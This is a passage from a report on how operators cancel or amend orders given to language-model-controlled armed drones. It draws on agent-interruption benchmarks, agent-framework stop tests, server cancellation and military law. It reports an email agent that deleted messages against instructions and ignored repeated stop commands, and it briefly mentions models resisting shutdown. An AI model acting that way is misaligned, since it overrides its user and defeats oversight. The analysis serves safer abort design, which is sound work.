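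A weapon's server could keep a list of protected places and refuse any attack on them, much as DroneServer enforces its permitted zone. The model would then have to interpret the negation only once, when it adds the bridge to the list, and the operator could check the list on screen. After that, the bridge would stay protected however long the mission lasted and whatever the model proposed. This works best for things that stay in one place. "Don't hit the ambulance" is much harder to enforce, because the system has to keep recognising the ambulance as it moves.

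Operators can also avoid negation by saying where the drones should go, much as air traffic controllers say "hold position". "Drones one and two, circle north of the river" contains no "not" and doesn't mention the bridge, so it should work with both kinds of model. But a positive order doesn't protect the bridge from later orders. If the next order is "hit the truck" and the truck has driven onto the bridge, only an entry for the bridge on the protected list would stop the attack.

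## Partial countermands and changed orders

Putting the bridge on a protected list can save it, but the rest of the mission may have depended on destroying it. After a partial countermand, the system therefore has to repair the plan while its drones are carrying it out.

### What the system has to work out

Suppose the operator launched the four drones with a longer order than before: "Drones one and two, destroy the bridge, and nobody flies over the school. Drones three and four, wait until the bridge is down, then destroy the truck." A few minutes later the operator says, "Leave the bridge, carry on with the truck." Even if the software transcribes every word correctly and interprets "leave" as "spare", it still has four things to do.

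1. Find the earlier order that the operator means. Here the word "bridge" identifies it. "Cancel that" would be much less clear if the operator had given several orders since.
2. Settle how far the cancellation reaches. The strike on the bridge is off, but the operator may still want drones 1 and 2 to watch the bridge.
3. Keep the rest in force. The ban on flying over the school came in the same sentence as the bridge strike, so a system that deletes the whole sentence also deletes the ban.
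4. Repair whatever depended on the cancelled part. Drones 3 and 4 are waiting for the bridge to fall, which will now never happen, and they could circle until their batteries run out.

Repairing the plan is partly a tactical decision. With the bridge still standing, the truck can escape across it, so drones 3 and 4 may need to attack sooner, but not while the truck is on the bridge. An operator who has just given a hurried eight-word order may not have considered this.

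### One sentence, two attacks

The reach of a cancellation can be ambiguous even when every word is correct. The table gives two readings each for two invented orders.

| What the operator says | Reading | Drones 1 and 2 (bridge) | Drones 3 and 4 (truck) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cancel the order to destroy the bridge and destroy the truck" | Cancel one strike and carry out the other | Break off | Attack |
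| The same | Cancel both strikes | Break off | Break off |
| "Cancel that", soon after "wait ten minutes before you hit the bridge" | Cancel the strike | Break off | Attack as planned |
| The same | Cancel the wait | Attack at once | Attack as planned |

In speech, a pause after "bridge" would usually make the first order clear, but a transcript may not show the pause. The second order is more dangerous, because an attempt to call off an attack could be read as an order to attack ten minutes earlier.

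A cautious system could act on the less destructive reading and then ask for clarification. This suits munitions that can attack again, though it can still cause harm, for instance if the truck is on its way to attack friendly troops. The software also has to notice that there are two readings, which may be harder. *SwitchVLA* (2025), which describes a robot model trained to change tasks, lists ambiguous or drifting human intent as a possible difficulty for its method. None of the experiments below tests how a system decides how much of an order a cancellation covers.

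### InterruptBench

The most detailed test of changed instructions comes from web browsing. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, introduced InterruptBench, a set of 165 tasks on five kinds of website, including a forum, a shop and a map. A language model clicks and types its way through each task, and partway through, the user changes the request in one of three ways:

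- An addition supplies a requirement that was missing.
- A revision corrects a mistake.
- A retraction removes a detail that the user no longer wants.

For each task, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a flawed first request and a message correcting it, and the researchers checked both by hand. Together they mean the same as the original task, so the right answer is known. Each model first worked on the flawed request alone. The researchers then replayed that run to the 60% point, inserted the correction and let the model continue. A run counted as a success only if the result fitted the changed request.

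| Model | Addition, after 10 more actions | Addition, after 30 | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50% | 55% | 54% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 44% | 41% | 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 38% | 37% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | – | 30% | 26% | 30% |
| Qwen3 | – | 26% | 26% | 28% |
| Mistral Large 3 | – | 23% | 18% | 19% |

The addition figures are approximate, and the last two columns follow from the paper's counts of successful tasks.

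Most of the successes came within about ten actions of the change, which is quick for a web task. But at 3.5 seconds per decision, the slowest model delay in Park and colleagues' drone tests, ten actions would take 35 seconds, and a weapon moving at 50 metres a second would fly 1,750 metres in that time. Removing one strike from a task list should take fewer actions than redoing a web search, so these figures are more a warning about complicated changes of plan than an estimate for a simple stop.

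The success rates don't show how often a model ignored the change. Zou and colleagues compared these runs with runs that never received the message, rather than with runs that had the correct request from the start. Some failures may therefore have happened because the task was hard.

The comparison also makes the retraction scores less impressive. Without the message, Opus still got the right result in 30% of retraction tasks, compared with 13% for additions and 2% for revisions. Ignoring a retraction was often harmless in these tasks because the narrower request happened to have the same answer, which would never be true for a weapon told to "leave the bridge".

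The message seems to have caused some failures. Across the six models, 203 retraction runs succeeded without the message, but 45 of the same tasks (22%) failed with it. The share was similar for additions (20 of 105). Chance could explain some of these failures, because a model may act differently each time it attempts a task. But they are consistent with the worry that changing one part of a request can disturb the rest.

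### Acknowledging a change without making it

One of the paper's examples resembles an error a drone could make. A user asked how much longer it takes to walk than to drive to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The model had already filled in a starting point and requested a route when the user added that the trip should start from Randyland, another place in the city. In the failed run, the old starting point stayed in the form, and the model reported times for the wrong route. In the successful run, the model changed the form and requested the route again before answering.

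A drone system could reply "bridge strike cancelled" while the bridge is still on its task list. An operator should therefore see the task list and the drones' status reports instead of relying on the model's reply.

Zou and colleagues also tried up to three changes in one task. Opus succeeded 21% of the time after one message, 36% after two and 42% after three. The rise is misleading because each of the three messages supplied something the task needed. Even with all three, Opus did worse than the 52 to 55% it reached in the tests with a single change. DeepSeek stopped improving after the second message.

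Opus did better when the message changing the order came at 80% of the run than at 20% (57% against 47%), while Sonnet did slightly worse (42% against 47%). The paper concludes that weaker models cope less well with late changes, but the conclusion is unreliable because the results contain identical rows for different models.

InterruptBench is also easier than a countermand in several ways. Its retractions remove only a detail, such as an extra filter on a search, and never cancel the task or a whole part of it. The changes also don't invalidate the progress a model has made, and a website waits while the model thinks. On the other hand, all six models date from 2025, and no rerun with the stronger models released since then seems to be public. The scores are probably out of date, but it is less safe to assume that newer models never leave an old value in a form.

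### Software built to accept changes

Developers have started designing software agents to handle changed instructions. According to *Revisable by Design* (2026), a user who changes a request must usually either wait for a result that may be wrong or interrupt the agent and lose all progress. The paper proposes agents that accept revisions while they continue to work.

*Apodex 1.1* (2026), a developer's account of its own research agent, describes training on corrections, changed priorities and commands to pause, resume or cancel. If a message changes the goal substantially, the software starts a new "task contract" and carries over only the work that is still valid. This would suit a partial countermand, because the system has to write down the revised mission. Someone still has to decide which parts of the original order remain valid, such as a ban on flying over a school.

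*Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 80,417 simulated navigation episodes in which a more urgent instruction interrupts a list of tasks. The agent must finish its current task, carry out the urgent one and then return to the list. This rule is sensible for a household robot fetching a book but would be dangerous in an armed drone, whose current task may be the strike that the operator is trying to prevent. A drone trained this way might also treat a countermand as a pause and later return to its original target, so "pause" and "cancel" need to be separate commands.

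A spoken change can also arrive while the system is talking. *IHBench* (2026) looks at how voice agents recover when a caller interrupts to correct something, such as which address an insurance claim is for. The agent has to stop talking, recognise the correction, use it and continue from the right step without repeating itself. An operator who hears a wrong read-back would interrupt in the same way, and the system would have to apply the correction to the order it was reading back.

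### Robots that carry on with the old task

A more basic problem is that vision-language-action models may continue the old task even when the new instruction is clear. In the next three studies, the robots received instructions as text, so speech recognition did not contribute to the failures.

In *ReSteer*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested three models that each completed over 90% of single tasks. When the instruction changed partway through a task, the average success rate fell to between 25% and 40%. The models tended to finish the old task instead of following the new instruction.

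Chen and colleagues blame the training data. Each demonstration has one instruction throughout, so once the robot's hand is close to the oven, the picture alone is enough to predict the next movement, and the model learns to ignore the words at that point. They measure this with the conditional mutual information I(A; L | S), which is how much the instruction L reveals about the action A when the state S is known. If it is zero, the robot moves the same way whatever the instruction.

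*Causeway* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured how an instruction's influence on a robot's movement fades as the movement proceeds. They swapped the instruction at different moments and compared the resulting movements. Shortly before the hand touched the object, the swap had between a tenth and a hundredth of its original effect. On a real arm, 43% of changes made during the approach succeeded, but only 14% of those made just before the grasp. When a change failed, the arm either stalled or continued towards the old object.

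*DeRail* (2026) found the same pattern in five models. π0.5 succeeded in 90% of simulated trials when the instruction changed after 10 steps, but in only 34% when it changed after 25. A real arm told to switch to the other of two blocks succeeded in 14 of 40 trials when the change came after 20 steps and in 8 of 40 when it came after 30. The researchers had deleted the queued movements, so leftover commands can't explain the failures.

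The same team trained a model on the instruction "remain still" and then gave it that instruction in the middle of other tasks. The robot often failed to stop, and tended to keep moving towards an object if its gripper was already close. This is probably the closest published experiment to a language abort on a model that outputs movements. If a munition's model has learned only from dives that end in a hit, "stop" might similarly have the least effect when the target fills the camera image.

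*VITA-E* (2025) created training examples of mid-task stops by inserting "Stop!" at random points in recorded robot tasks. Its model also produces control outputs separate from its movements, so that other software can respond to an interruption directly.

### Pushing a robot towards the new order

*DeRail* describes a remedy that needs no further training. The software asks the model what it would do under the new instruction and under the old one, then exaggerates the difference:

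action = new + w × (new − old)

Suppose a drone's model would steer it straight ahead under the old order and 5 degrees right under the new one. With w = 0.6, the drone adds 0.6 times the difference and turns 5 + 0.6 × 5 = 8 degrees right. In one simulated test, this method raised the success rate from 6.7% to 35.4%. A fuller version, which also steers the robot away from other tasks it might drift toward, reached 45.4%.

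Wang and colleagues tried a version of the same formula and gained at most 3.6 percentage points on average. The two results may be compatible, because they changed the instruction later in the task, or after it had ended. By then the old and new instructions can produce almost identical actions. If the new order turns the drone by only 0.1 degrees, the formula increases that to 0.16, which is still too small to help.

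Their own method first brings the robot back to a position from which the model has learned to start the new task. It adjusts numbers inside the model so that the model itself produces the return movement. On the real arm, success just before the grasp rose from 14% to 94%. The method needs a suitable return position from demonstrations of the new task. For a munition, that position might be the holding circle it flew before its dive, and a wave-off already returns it there without a model.

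Chen and colleagues instead trained a model on examples in which the instruction changes partway through. This raised the success rate by about ten percentage points in simulation and multiplied it by 2.2 in a real kitchen.

### Small corrections

An operator may want to adjust an attack without cancelling it, for example by saying "further left". The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) describes earlier robots that change their movement in response to such instructions while continuing the task. In one system, the feedback updates the robot's safety limits, which a conventional controller enforces. This resembles the protected list for the bridge.

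But a good correction doesn't always help. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) had a model write corrections for failed robot attempts, such as lowering the gripper further before closing it. Of 50 corrections checked, all were feasible and 44 identified the cause of the failure. The corrections still helped less than letting the robot try again. For a munition with a wave-off, breaking off and making another pass might similarly work better than sending it corrections during the dive.

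A useful test of spoken changes would need to measure what *One Word, Different Action* (2026) calls decision invariance and decision sensitivity. "Leave the bridge" and "spare the bridge" should produce the same result, while "leave the bridge" and "leave the truck" should produce different ones. Existing drone studies offer little help. For example, Iannoli and colleagues ran their simulated swarm missions without human intervention after the start, so nobody changed an order.

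### How armies amend an order

Armies have a standard form for changing part of a plan, the fragmentary order. According to a US Army training task on the University of Toledo's website, it can be oral or written and covers only the parts of the original order that have changed. It keeps all five of the original's headings in the same sequence, which in American practice runs from situation to command and signals. The form removes the need to repeat information from the basic order, according to the Department of Defense's dictionary entry for *fragmentary order*.

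Anything the new order leaves out stays in force, but a military police manual on The Black Vault, an online archive of government documents, lets the writer omit unchanged items only if the order remains clear. The manual also says that this kind of order has no prescribed format, but the training task requires the standard one.

This form could help a model with the first two jobs in a partial countermand, because a change under a known heading shows which part of the plan the commander means, and the rest stands. But the recipient must still remember the original order and apply the change correctly. The model in the map example failed to apply the change correctly, and Gamage's tests suggest that some models gradually stop following rules given early in a session.

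A better arrangement might be to let the operator state only the change and have ordinary software produce the complete new order. With numbered tasks, it could look like this:

| Task | Original order | What the operator says | Current order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drones 1 and 2 destroy the bridge | "Cancel task one" | Cancelled; drones 1 and 2 circle |
| 2 | When task 1 is complete, drones 3 and 4 destroy the truck | Nothing | On hold; the operator must decide when to attack |
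| 3 | Nobody flies over the school | Nothing | In force |

Because task 2 refers to task 1 by number, simple software can detect that the truck strike depends on something that will never happen, then ask the operator about that point alone. The model receives the full current order each time, so it doesn't have to reconstruct the mission from a series of changes.

No published test seems to compare this format with free speech for a language model. The format should help most with models that plan in text, and much less with a vision-language-action model that has stopped responding to words once it is near the target. The operator also has to learn the task numbers or read them from a screen. With a screen, the operator could instead cancel task 1 by tapping it.

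## Stopping actions that are already under way

Tapping task 1 on a screen cancels it in the plan, but the bridge strike may still go ahead. By the time the operator cancels it, the order to destroy the bridge may exist in several other places:

- The strike command has left the model and is waiting in a queue for the radio.
- The model is still writing a response that it began before the cancellation, and the response will end with a strike command.
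- Drones 1 and 2 already hold the command and need nothing more from the ground.
- Another agent has a copy of the plan. If every drone carries its own model, drone 3 may take over the bridge when drone 1 turns away.

Nobody seems to have published a test of this on armed drones. The evidence comes from the servers that run language models and from software agents, in which a language model works through a task using tools such as an email account.

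### An email agent that kept going

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her main email inbox. According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), she had told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". It had done this well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, but it began deleting emails from the real one. PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini* reproduces a post in which Yue wrote that she couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini hosting it.

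Accounts of the damage differ. TechBriefly reports more than 200 deleted emails, and OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary, gives "hundreds". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails. All three agree that Yue repeatedly told the agent to stop and that it carried on, but they all seem to depend on Yue's own posts.

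According to the database, Yue said the agent lost her instruction during context compaction. When a conversation gets too long for a model, the software replaces the older part with a summary, and this summary apparently left out the rule about waiting. A drone system that compacted a long mission in the same way could lose the ban on flying over the school. Such a loss is more abrupt than the gradual fading Gamage measured.

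Compaction explains why the agent started deleting, but not why the later stop messages failed. OpenClaw's documentation page *Steering queue* suggests a possible reason, although the software may have worked differently in February. By default, a message that arrives while the agent is working doesn't interrupt tools that are already running, and the model receives it only once they finish. If the model has requested several actions in sequence, the software can skip those that haven't started, but actions requested in parallel all go ahead. Two other modes hold the message until the whole run ends, and a separate interrupt mode aborts the run. An orchestrator that worked like the default mode could skip the second of two strikes only if it had ordered them in sequence.

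OpenClaw also has fixed stop phrases, which work more like a dedicated abort. A test version numbered for 24 February, the day after Yue's post, added phrases such as "stop openclaw" in several languages, made "do not do that" a stop command, and allowed punctuation at the end, as in "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" (OpenClaw, 2026). The message must still contain only the phrase, so "Do not do that to the bridge" wouldn't match and would presumably go to the model like any other message.

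Other products also separate the two channels. On the coding service Replit, queued follow-up messages wait until the agent finishes its current turn, while a separate Stop control interrupts the work, according to Replit's *Message Queue*. Typed corrections are getting faster, though. OpenClaw's *Release notes* (2026) for a September version announce that, on supported connections, users can correct ongoing work before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finishes its response.

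### Actions that land after a cancellation

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested whether the stop functions in six agent frameworks do what their names suggest. An agent framework is a software library that connects a model to its tools and manages each run. Most of the tests used no language model, so any failure in them came from the surrounding software. Khan wrote small programs that tried to perform an action, stopped them in various ways, and logged when the action took effect.

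| What the operator does | What can still happen | Frameworks affected |
|---|---|---|
| Cancels a run | The action takes effect after the framework has reported the cancellation | 6 of 6, for at least one ordinary type of tool |
| Sets a time limit | The action takes effect after the limit has passed | 4 of 6 |
| Pauses a run to approve one action | Another action in the same step goes ahead during the pause | 5 of 5 that have such a pause |
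| Resumes a paused run | An action from before the pause happens a second time | 2 of 5 tested |

Whether a cancellation worked often depended on how the action's code was written and run, which an operator would never see. In three of the frameworks, an action stopped cleanly when its code was written to accept interruptions, but the same action went ahead when it ran on a separate thread, as ordinary blocking code often does. An orchestrator could therefore cancel a reconnaissance task reliably but not a strike task, only because different programmers wrote the two tools.

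The pause result could matter even more for swarms. In 1,000 randomly generated workflows on one framework, all 577 actions scheduled in the same step as an approval request went ahead before anyone had decided, while none of the 694 actions that came after the request or in a later step did. In another test, an action reached a real web address half a second before a simulated operator rejected it, so no person could have reacted in time.

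Khan then ran the same framework with four language models on three tasks chosen to provoke the problem, and an action went ahead despite the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. On customer-service tasks that Khan hadn't written, GPT-4o and a Claude model mostly made changes one at a time, which avoids the problem. A drone orchestrator may not have this protection, since one of its main purposes is to attack with several drones at once.

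Khan also collected 13 public reports of such failures from the frameworks' users. In one, a process in the LlamaIndex framework ran to completion after its run had been cancelled or timed out. These reports confirm that the problem occurs outside the laboratory, but we can't tell from them how often it occurs, because there is no count of the runs that stopped correctly.

To fix this, Khan built a gate, a separate program outside the framework that checks every action just before it takes effect. After a cancellation, it blocks any action that arrives late. In the tests it prevented every failure and added about a millisecond per action. Khan designed both the gate and the tests, so independent confirmation would be useful. The gate also works only if every action passes through it. On a drone system, it could block a strike command still on the ground, but it couldn't stop one that drone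 1 had already received.

### Versioned execution

Old work can also remain in the model's own server. In *Serving a Revisable World*, a 2026 paper from Nvidia, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues measured what happens when a user changes a request while the server is still processing it. Today's servers usually abort the old request and start a new one. In 18 such aborts on vLLM, a widely used server program, 170 tokens of abandoned output still reached the recipient because they had already left the part of the server that handled the abort and were waiting in later queues.

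That is about nine tokens per abort, which hardly matters in a chat but could be enough to complete a short strike command in a drone system.

In one test, a replacement instruction arrived while the server was still processing a long prompt, and had to wait 3.21 seconds for the graphics processor to reach a point where it could stop. A weapon flying at 50 metres a second covers about 160 metres in that time.

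Zhang and colleagues' solution, called RETIRE, gives each piece of work a version number. Only the current version may send output or change stored data. When a request changes, the server goes through five stages:

1. Advance. It raises the version number, and from then on refuses anything that carries the old one.
2. Fence. It starts no more work for the old version and waits for work in progress to reach a safe stopping point.
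3. Align. It determines which finished work is still valid for the new request, such as the part of the prompt that both versions share.
4. Resume. It starts the new version from that valid work.
5. Reclaim. It frees the memory that the old version used, without delaying the new one.

The paper's rule is "revoke first, preserve second". Once the server revokes the old version, that version may still be running, but its results have no effect. The server then decides what to keep. Deciding takes time, and if the server did it first, the old version could go on sending output in the meantime.

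With RETIRE, none of the abandoned tokens reached the recipient. On the long prompt, the old work stopped in 0.129 seconds instead of 3.21, but the whole change, including the new computation, took 9.86 seconds instead of 14.6. A weapon should therefore abandon its old plan without waiting for the new one.

The team also replayed two minutes of real interruptions to coding agents, in which users changed their requests 24 times. The ordinary server delivered about 40,000 obsolete tokens, and only three of nine final requests produced any output. With RETIRE, the server delivered no obsolete tokens, and all nine requests produced output. A commander who changes an order several times in a minute could face the same problem, because an ordinary server might still be working on the first version. Nvidia ran these tests on its own design and repeated each only a few times. RETIRE controls what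 a model's server sends out, and leaves actions in the outside world to the agent software.

### Blocking a stale strike order

Zhang and colleagues tested this only on computer servers, so applying it to a weapon is an inference. Suppose every task in the earlier mission carries a version number, and the bridge strike is at version 1. When the operator cancels it, the server raises the bridge task to version 2, which contains no attack. The old strike command then comes out of a queue, still marked "bridge, version 1". The software that checks commands before they reach the radio finds that the version numbers don't match and blocks the command.

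The comparison involves no language model and takes almost no time. It works even if nobody knew the command was in the queue. Because version numbers only go up, an old message that arrives late can't reinstate the strike.

Where the check takes place determines what it can stop:

| Where the old order is | Check on the ground | Check on the drone |
|---|---|---|
| In a queue for the radio | Stops it | Stops it, if the drone knows the new number |
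| In a response the model is still writing | Stops it | Stops it, if the drone knows the new number |
| Already on drone 1 | Too late | Stops it, if the drone knows the new number |
| In drone 3's copy of the plan | Too late | Stops it, if drone 3 also checks and knows the new number |

The drone can receive the new version number only by radio, so a jammed link would leave it with version 1 and a valid order to attack. Permission that expires unless renewed could solve this if each renewal specified the version it applied to, because the ground station would stop renewing version 1 as soon as the operator cancelled it.

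Designers also have to decide how often to check. RETIRE checks the number at several points, finally when the recipient collects the output, because a result can become obsolete while it waits. A drone that checked only before its dive would miss a cancellation sent during the dive, so it would have to keep checking until its cut-off time. Its warhead could check once more just before detonating.

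If the whole mission had a single version number, cancelling the bridge strike would also invalidate the truck strike and the ban on flying over the school. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by giving a separate number to each "scope", a group of work that changes together. For the drones, each numbered task could be its own scope. This still depends on choosing the right scope. If a model mistook "leave the bridge" for a change to the truck task, the version check would block the truck strike and allow the bridge strike.

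The check also does not stop a model from ordering the same strike again, so the protected list covers that case. If the orchestrator replans and still treats the bridge as a target, its new order will carry the current number and pass the check. *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) found that a plan an application has cancelled can also survive in a model's cached state and affect its later actions.

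### Interrupting a model while it reasons

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, often at length, before it answers, so an operator's change may arrive while it is still reasoning. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2026, first appeared October 2025), Wu, Miroyan and colleagues tested such interruptions on mathematics and programming problems. They let each model solve a problem once, cut its reasoning at points between 10% and 90% of the way through, inserted a message and let the model continue. The main tests used three openly available models with 8 to 24 billion parameters.

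| Message | Failure | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Stop reasoning and answer now | Reasoning leakage | The model continued its reasoning inside the answer, which became up to ten times as long |
| Answer faster | Panic | The model broke off its reasoning almost at once and gave a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by up to 30% |
| The problem has changed | Self-doubt | The model questioned the change and continued with the old problem, and accuracy fell by up to 60% when changes came late |

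In the programming tasks, the leaked reasoning of some models appeared in code comments. The software had formally ended the reasoning, but the model continued it while the user waited. An interface that displayed "planning stopped" at that point would mislead an operator.

Self-doubt, in which a model distrusts an update it has received, is the most relevant failure for changed missions. Wu and colleagues tested for it by altering each problem and then sending a correction that restored the original. After receiving a corrected range of numbers, one model kept returning to the range in the first version. They attribute roughly 80% of the errors after such corrections to self-doubt. A new order such as "Leave the bridge" contradicts the original order just as directly, so a model might take it for a mistake.

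A short text in the model's own voice, saying that the user had sent the change and that the model had verified this, removed the problem on the two easier sets of mathematics questions but helped only partly on harder mathematics and on programming. On a weapon, the text would also have to be true. A model told that every change is genuine would accept one from an enemy on the same frequency, so the system has to authenticate the sender before the message reaches the model.

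Results for newer models are limited. GPT-OSS-120B showed all three failures. It panicked more often than the smaller 20-billion-parameter version (52.8% against 30.7%) but leaked less reasoning. Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano showed similar patterns. Wu and colleagues couldn't interrupt closed commercial models in the same way, because the companies don't let users edit a model's reasoning. They approximated the test by having GPT-5.4-Mini write its reasoning as part of its answer. They again found all three failures, but warn that this doesn't measure the model's normal reasoning. No comparable results seem to exist for the strongest models of autumn 2026.

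None of the messages in this study told a model to do nothing, and even "stop" meant "stop and answer". For a plain abort, ordinary software can end the model's process and tell the drones to break off without relying on the model. Researchers have also found that models sometimes resist being shut down, which is another reason not to make an abort depend on the model.

An amendment or a partial countermand still needs a new plan, and the designer has to choose whether the model continues from where it was interrupted or starts again. In most of Wu and colleagues' tests, continuing after a change took less computation than restarting but was often less accurate. A munition with a wave-off can avoid this trade-off if the software breaks off the attack first. The model can then restart from the complete new order while the munition circles, provided the battery lasts.

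## Comparing the two channels against legal and engineering requirements

Commanders have a legal duty to call off some attacks, and designers of weapons and other dangerous machines have to follow rules about stopping these machines. These requirements give a standard for comparing the language channel with a dedicated abort, though nobody wrote them with language models in mind.

### The duty to cancel an attack

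The duty comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions. By April 2010, 169 states had agreed to be bound by it, according to *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (International Committee of the Red Cross, 2010).

Under Article 57(2)(b), an attacker must cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military one or has special protection, as a hospital does. The same applies if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Diakonia's *IHL principle of precautions in attack*, a guide from a Swedish aid organisation, adds that attackers can't rely only on earlier estimates and must account for changes on the ground. For example, a strike on an empty bridge may be lawful at launch but become unlawful two minutes later if a line of buses drives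 onto it.

The treaty is less clear about an attacker who can no longer stop. Article 57(2)(a), on planning, requires "feasible" precautions, but 57(2)(b), on cancelling or suspending an attack, omits that word. Read literally, it would make a commander break the law by failing to stop a munition half a second from impact, even though nobody could stop it. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law avoids this by wording the duty as doing "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend. The *Tallinn Manual*, a guide to the law of cyber operations, also treats feasibility as the general standard for precautions, but notes that the treaty requires "all reasonable" precautions for operations at sea or in the air that aren't aimed at targets on land. Queguiner writes in the ICRC's journal that these rules are worded flexibly because mistakes and misjudgements are inevitable.

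The duty to stop a particular munition therefore seems to end at its cut-off time. But the cut-off depends partly on the design, and Article 57(2)(a) also covers the choice of weapon. Suppose either of two munitions could destroy a truck in a town. An operator can stop the first by button until it is 185 metres from the target, and the second by voice only until it is 445 metres away. A commander who has both would need a reason for choosing the second. This argument has limits, because armies lawfully fire artillery shells that nobody can call back, and the treaty contains no general duty to use weapons that can be aborted.

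Article 57 applies to each attack separately. If civilians are on the bridge, the commander has to cancel the bridge strike but may continue with the truck. Pressing a button that stops all four drones complies with the law, but it also ends the truck strike. If a spoken order to stop only the bridge strike works, the commander can comply and still attack the truck.

The United States, which is running the Orchestrator challenge, has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. It also has its own policy on weapons with autonomous functions.

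### Directive 3000.09

That policy is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). Testing must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its attacks within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original directive in 2012, points out in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the limit on area is new and that "sufficient confidence" replaced the stricter "ensure".

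This rule makes the weapon stop when it is about to exceed its limits. It doesn't help an operator who changes their mind while the weapon is well within those limits. For that case, the directive requires an interface with clear feedback on the system's status and "clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions".

Only operator-supervised autonomous weapons must, by definition, let an operator end an attack. They can choose their own targets, but a person must be able to intervene before they do unacceptable damage, even when they malfunction. Semi-autonomous weapons, which include "fire and forget" missiles, attack only targets that an operator has selected, and their definition does not require that the operator be able to end an attack.

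Whether a language-tasked weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous may depend on the sentence it is given. "Destroy the blue truck east of the airfield" selects one target, so the weapon acts semi-autonomously. "Destroy any trucks that cross the river" describes a general class of targets, which the directive doesn't count as selecting them, so the same drone would be acting as an autonomous weapon. Most weapons with both modes need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, unless the deputy secretary waives this for urgent military need. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons covers those without any mode "intended" to be autonomous. If a weapon accepts both kinds of sentence, a manufacturer's claim to have intended only the first would be hard to believe.

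The directive doesn't prescribe what a weapon must do when it loses its link. It lists "communications degradation" and jamming among the causes of failure, and designers have to reduce the probability and consequences of failures to acceptable levels. A weapon without a link can't get more input from its operator, so if it also can't keep within its limits, it has to stop. If it can keep within them, the directive doesn't seem to forbid it from finishing the attack, as Ukrainian drones with target lock do.

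Scharre also notes that the 2012 version exempted supervised defensive weapons from senior review only if people were near enough to shut them down by hand. The 2023 version dropped that condition, so more stop orders will depend on a network.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. No update appears to be public as of early December. Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the memorandum to ask what would protect soldiers and allies if a revision shortened testing or limited operators' judgement. In the letter, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he credits the current rules with ensuring that weapons "allow for termination". Shorter testing would be a bigger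 problem for a language channel than for a button, because a language channel needs much more testing.

### International commitments

More than fifty states have endorsed the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, an American initiative that is not legally binding. It calls for safeguards against failures, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. One of the Pentagon's AI principles, which Directive 3000.09 repeats, is almost identical.

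Both texts are about malfunctions, but a drone flying towards the bridge it was told to destroy is working as intended, even if buses are now crossing. The commander's duty to stop it therefore comes from Article 57. When there is a malfunction, it may well be in the language model, and a stop order that has to pass through the same model is then a poor remedy.

The states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines and blinding lasers, have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. Their expert group, the GGE on LAWS, adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair's remarks in a UN transcript of a preparatory meeting. An earlier draft, the group's *Rolling text* (2025), provisionally described these weapons as able to "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. This definition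 may leave out some language-tasked weapons, because if an operator has named a truck as the target, it's debatable whether the weapon selected it.

The last round of talks apparently weakened the text. According to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which retells a Washington Post report, the US and Russian delegations secured the removal of requirements that systems operate "predictably" and "reliably" and that a person verify a target identified by AI before the strike. In a statement transcribed by the UN, Türkiye said that, in its view, the text doesn't demand constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use.

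In a working paper for the September session, the ICRC (2026) proposed restricting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature. This would remove part of the problem by excluding targets such as bridges, which are civilian objects that become lawful targets because of how an army uses them, and whose status can change while the drones are in the air. An operator might still have to call off an attack on a tank, which is military by nature, because of the people around it.

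The convention's Review Conference ended early on 21 November 2026 with a two-year mandate to work out an instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding. The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", as Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports. Existing humanitarian law still applies to these weapons in the meantime, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains.

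Article 57, Directive 3000.09 and the Political Declaration don't specify the channel for a stop order, and the reports on the UN text don't mention one either. A "clear procedure" for deactivating a function could be a red button or a line in the manual telling the operator to say "stop". There is a good argument for leaving the channel unspecified, since rules that name a technology go out of date quickly. But a manufacturer could then offer a microphone as the only way to stop the weapon and claim to comply, and reviewers would have to judge the claim on test results.

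### What safety engineers expect from a stop control

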